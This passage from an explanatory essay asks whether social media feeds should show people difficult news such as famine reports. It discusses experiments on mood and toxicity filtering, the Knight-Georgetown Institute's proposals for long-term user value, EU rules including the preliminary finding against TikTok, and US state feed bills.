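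The test would have to be large. If 30% of people accept the offer and their scores on a knowledge quiz rise by 0.3 standard deviations, the average rise among everyone who got the offer is 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the platform would need about 1,900 people in each group to take the quiz.

The quiz should come at least a week after the stories and ask about details, such as what is stopping aid convoys, because people can answer broader questions from headlines alone. The researchers should also ask people how they felt that evening and the next day, and check after three months whether they still use the feature. They need to measure reading across the whole week, because someone who used to come across 12 minutes of hard news a week by chance and now reads ten minutes, all on Sunday, is reading two minutes less.

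A second random split, among people who have the feature, would test the rule about dislike. The main ranker would ignore missed sessions and hard stories scrolled past for half of them, and learn from those signals as usual for the other half. If the rule matters, the second half should see fewer hard stories in their ordinary feeds than the first half after a couple of months.

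## Should a feed show people what they would rather avoid?

A weekly session of hard stories is easy to defend because the user has asked for it. It is much harder to say what a feed should do for someone who hasn't asked, or who has made clear that they would rather not hear about the famine.

### Some news for everyone

Yu and colleagues, who used hidden news videos to retrain people's YouTube recommendations, argue that citizens should see some verified information about public affairs. They cite research suggesting that people who know little about politics are more likely to vote against their own interests and to fall for manipulative rhetoric. They don't want people to watch only news, and accept entertainment and "silly memes" alongside it.

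They also think platforms already shape what people see. By the estimates they cite, recommendations drive 75% to 95% of what people consume on platforms, so a platform that recommends almost no news has made a choice for its users. Listing posts by date isn't neutral either. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that chronological feeds reward people who post constantly, and cites research in which such feeds showed people more political and untrustworthy content.

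Some people defend recommenders by saying that they give users what they want. Yu and colleagues compare this to serving only ice cream and cake because people ask for them, when oatmeal and soup are healthier. They admit that their position is "open to critique" and mention growing complaints about elitism in social science.

The food comparison is weaker than it looks. Doctors can show how a diet of ice cream affects people, whereas the extra news in the YouTube experiment had no detectable effect on participants' political attitudes or the accuracy of their beliefs. Someone also has to decide which news to promote. Relying on one company's ratings of news outlets is reasonable for an experiment, but harder to justify for a site with about 1.7 billion monthly visitors. Readers who dislike an editor's judgement can switch newspapers more easily than YouTube users can find a comparable site.

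Platforms can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't justify steering them however the platforms like. A platform can still tell users what it is doing and let them switch it off. The participants in the YouTube experiment had at least agreed to install the extension. If a platform secretly added news to everyone's viewing history, its users would not have agreed to it.

The case for showing people information they would rather avoid is strongest when their ignorance harms others. A badly informed voter helps to choose a government for everyone else, and if a smoker with small children avoids reading about second-hand smoke, the children bear much of the harm. The case is weakest when ignorance affects only the uninformed person, as with a test for an untreatable condition. The usual objection, that showing people such information is paternalistic because it interferes with their choices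 for their own good, is therefore only partly true. But a platform would have to know who smokes before it could show smokers an article about second-hand smoke, and many people would object more to the platform knowing this than to seeing the article.

### The right to look away

Some people avoid the news to look after themselves. *Friends, relatives, sanity, and health* found that nearly 40% of its American respondents said politics caused them stress. About a fifth or more said they had lost sleep, felt tired or been depressed because of it, and 4% said it had led them to consider suicide. People can be wrong about what causes their stress, but these reports are still hard to dismiss.

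Platforms also have no mandate to improve people. They are unelected and make their money from advertising, and a company allowed to decide what citizens need to know could also decide that they don't need to know about its own conduct. But platforms have no mandate to rank by engagement either, so this argument supports letting users decide more than it supports leaving the ranking alone.

There is experimental evidence that negative material lowers people's mood, at least briefly. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports four studies with 1,145 participants. In the first two, participants browsed the web and shared their browsing history, and software scored each page's text for negative language. Those who read more negative pages had slightly worse mental health. The correlations were about 0.13 and 0.14, so the tone of people's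 reading accounted for less than 2% of the differences in their mental health.

The third study tested cause and effect. Of 102 participants, about half read two very negative pages and the rest read two neutral ones. The first group felt worse afterwards. When everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, that group chose pages that scored about 30% higher for negative language. This suggests a loop in which negative pages lower people's mood and a low mood leads them to more negative pages. Kelly and Sharot suggest that recommenders trained on past behaviour could strengthen this loop, though they didn't test this.

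In the fourth study, some participants saw labels beside search results showing whether each page tended to make people feel better or worse. They chose fewer negative pages than participants who saw no labels, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

A platform could easily misuse mood labels. Kelly and Sharot warn that negative information "may be lifesaving" for someone looking up the link between smoking and cancer, so they don't recommend labelling pages by mood alone. Their tool also scores how much a page is likely to teach people and how far it can guide their actions. A famine report might score badly on mood but well on knowledge, and reasonably well on action if it explains how to donate. Readers could use these scores to decide whether to read the report even if it would make them feel worse.

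These studies measured mood within minutes of reading and scored pages by their language. They don't show that following news of a famine for a month makes people ill.

### Feeling better and doing less

Bad feelings can also be useful. Feinberg and Ford (2020), in *The Political Is Personal*, asked 198 Americans to keep a diary for two weeks and another 811 to keep one for three weeks. Political events regularly upset people, and being upset was associated with worse well-being but also with more motivation. In the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*, Brett Ford says that those who cope well with this kind of stress tend to take less part in politics.

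The best reply to the argument from health is probably that avoiding difficult news can harm other people. A reader who puts a famine out of their mind feels better, but the people who might have received a donation don't get it. Neither the platform nor the reader will notice that harm.

Upsetting people doesn't reliably get them to act. In *Politics embodied*, people who felt political anger, anxiety and disgust more strongly in their bodies took part in politics more. In *A Nation Veering off Course*, Americans who thought the country was failing to live up to its values felt less able to make a difference and reported worse well-being. Both findings are correlations, so being active in politics may make people angrier about it, and feeling powerless may give people a darker view of the country. A platform couldn't use these findings to justify making its feed more upsetting.

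### What happened when researchers hid hostile posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding hostile posts on Facebook, X and Reddit made people feel worse.

They recruited American adults who used social media on a computer and asked them to install a browser extension, without telling them what it did. For 60% of participants, the extension hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. Another 20% had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and the last 20% had nothing hidden. The software that scored the posts estimates what share of people would call a piece of text rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above a third. (For half of the filtered group, it also hid posts that treated opponents as inferior or less than human.)

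The filter removed nearly all toxic material, which made up 7.75% of what the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. Participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before the filter started and again after six weeks. On a combined index, the filtered group's symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.25. That was a rise of 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression.

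The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either kind rose by 12 percentage points, from 31% to 43%. But the average change was only about a point on each scale, so many of the people who crossed the cutoff were probably already close to it.

Hiding posts at random made no clear difference to symptoms, so a shorter or disrupted feed alone doesn't explain the result. The effect was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025. The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although people dropped out at similar rates in each group. It also covers only people who do much of their browsing on a computer.

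Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, though this figure comes from only about 170 people because the researchers added the question late. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics. Angry posts from friends are unpleasant, but they also show what those friends care about.

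The researchers also considered that a cleaner feed might give people a rosier view of others. They asked participants to estimate how often various kinds of discrimination happen and how much of a bonus payment people in another study had given to charity. Hiding hostility for six weeks had no clear effect on their answers.

### Hostile posts and difficult facts

Filtering out hostility is very different from filtering out difficult information. A calm report that 10,000 people have starved to death would probably pass a hostility filter because it isn't hostile. The filter would be much more likely to hide a friend's post that calls the minister who cut food aid a murderer, and any news about the famine in that post would be hidden too.

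It also did little to protect people from views they disagreed with. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the user's own party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear. On X and Reddit too, toxic political posts that clearly favoured one party usually favoured the user's own.

The experiment therefore can't show whether reading about a famine is good or bad for people. It is evidence against the assumption that people will feel better once a platform removes whatever looks unpleasant. This is compatible with Kelly and Sharot's results, because reading two gloomy web pages by strangers can lower someone's mood for a few minutes even if no longer seeing their friends' arguments is worse for them over six weeks.

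Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, since other research links online hate speech to violence against minorities. They suggest platforms could label hostile posts and let users decide whether to look, or moderate posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers and institutions.

### What people would want on reflection

The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that platforms serve what it calls long-term value to users, meaning the preferences people have when they think carefully and look ahead. On this view, the platform doesn't have to decide what is good for people. It should show famine reports to someone who wants to follow the famine but keeps scrolling past them, and hide dieting videos from someone who wants to stop watching them but can't.

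The institute treats the settings users choose as the best evidence of these preferences. Where users haven't chosen any, a platform could look at which accounts they follow, or survey some users and predict what the others would say. Regret is a sign that a platform is misjudging what users want. The institute cites a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer felt that way about YouTube or Netflix.

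Only a fraction of users ever change their settings, so the feed would have to predict most people's "considered" preferences from strangers' survey answers. That may still be better than predicting them from strangers' clicks, but it is very different from asking each person.

People can also think carefully and still want to avoid information they ought to see. A smoker may decide, after some thought, that they would rather not know what their smoke does to their children. A feed that followed only the smoker's considered preferences would leave that information out. And people can't ask for news about a famine they have never heard of.

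Yu and colleagues say that their approach doesn't go against users' wishes, because surveys suggest that people want more factual and informative content. For people who want such content, the civic argument and the argument from considered preferences lead to the same feed. The two arguments lead to different feeds only for someone who has thought about it and still doesn't want the news.

A reasonable compromise would be to include a small amount of public affairs news in everyone's feed by default, with a clear notice and an off switch for anyone who finds it unbearable. This would reach people who had never thought to ask for such news. Some people would turn it off for bad reasons, and a platform should usually accept that. A flood warning for the user's own street is an exception, because the danger is immediate and almost no one would want the warning hidden.

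### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to disclose the main factors their recommenders use. These disclosures have revealed little so far. In March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that only TikTok and Snap had disclosed anything about how much weight each factor gets, and both gave the most weight to engagement. A user can learn from the disclosures that a feed counts viewing time, but not whether it has stopped showing them famine reports.

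Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. On such a feed, skipping yesterday's famine report shouldn't make today's less likely to appear. Most of these feeds are chronological or rank posts using very general information. They tend to be hard to find, so few people use them. And a chronological feed helps only if the user follows a newspaper that covers the famine.

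The largest platforms must also assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. In principle, a regulator could argue that a feed with almost no news poses such a risk. But the latest case against TikTok concerns people seeing too much distressing material. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Act by leading people into "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

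According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that when someone repeatedly watches or likes such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes the findings, which aren't final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) lists two preliminary findings against TikTok from earlier the same year, on addictive design and the protection of minors.

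If TikTok responds by breaking up long runs of similar videos, someone can still see the famine report between a cooking video and a football clip. But if it shows fewer sad videos of every kind, the report could disappear along with the material that worried the Commission.

### Rules that give news a better place

Some European laws give public-interest media a prominent position, but they were written with television in mind. EU law allows member states to require prominence for broadcasting services of general interest, and Britain's Media Act 2024 does something similar for public service broadcasters' apps on smart televisions. These rules make the BBC's app easier to find on a television, but they don't move a BBC report up a ranked feed on Instagram.

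The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, deals more directly with social media. Before a very large platform removes or restricts a recognised news outlet's content for breaking the platform's own terms, it must normally explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply. This could protect a famine report that a platform wants to hide because its photographs are too graphic, but not one that is ranked low because the software predicts people will scroll past it.

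### Bills for long-term value

In the United States, the Knight-Georgetown Institute has turned its proposals into draft legislation, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). It would require platforms to disclose the data and weights their recommenders use, and the measures by which they judge the teams that build them. A team whose bonus depends on viewing time has little reason to consider whether users are glad to have read about a subject such as pension reform. The *Better Feeds Model Bill* argues that publishing the measures would encourage companies to reward teams for giving users something of value.

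Platforms would also have to run long-term tests. Whenever they changed the ranking, they would leave some users on the old version for at least 12 months and compare the two groups. A change that makes visits longer in the first month might lead more people to quit by the end of the year, and a two-week test would miss that. Platforms could also use the tests to find out whether a new ranking leaves people knowing less about the world, but only if they measured what users know. The proposals call for measures of long-term value to users, which needn't include knowledge.

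Lawmakers in three states introduced versions of these proposals in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* would require that recommenders using personal data maximise at least one measure of long-term user value by default from 1 January 2027. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* describes similar bills in both chambers of the Minnesota legislature and says that a bill in Alabama includes some of the provisions.

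Most bills of this kind fail. In its 2025 guide, the institute counted more than 75 state bills on social media algorithms introduced in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those laws in court.

If these proposals became law, their effect on people's exposure to difficult news would depend on what users want. Someone who asks for news about the famine should get more of it, and someone who asks for gardening videos should get those instead. None of the proposals requires platforms to show anyone the news, and such a requirement would probably face serious trouble under the First Amendment. In late 2024, a federal court let California restrict personalised feeds for children, distinguishing between algorithms that express a point of view and those that only maximise the time people spend. A law against maximising viewing time could survive on that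 reasoning, but a law requiring platforms to promote particular subjects would be much harder to defend.
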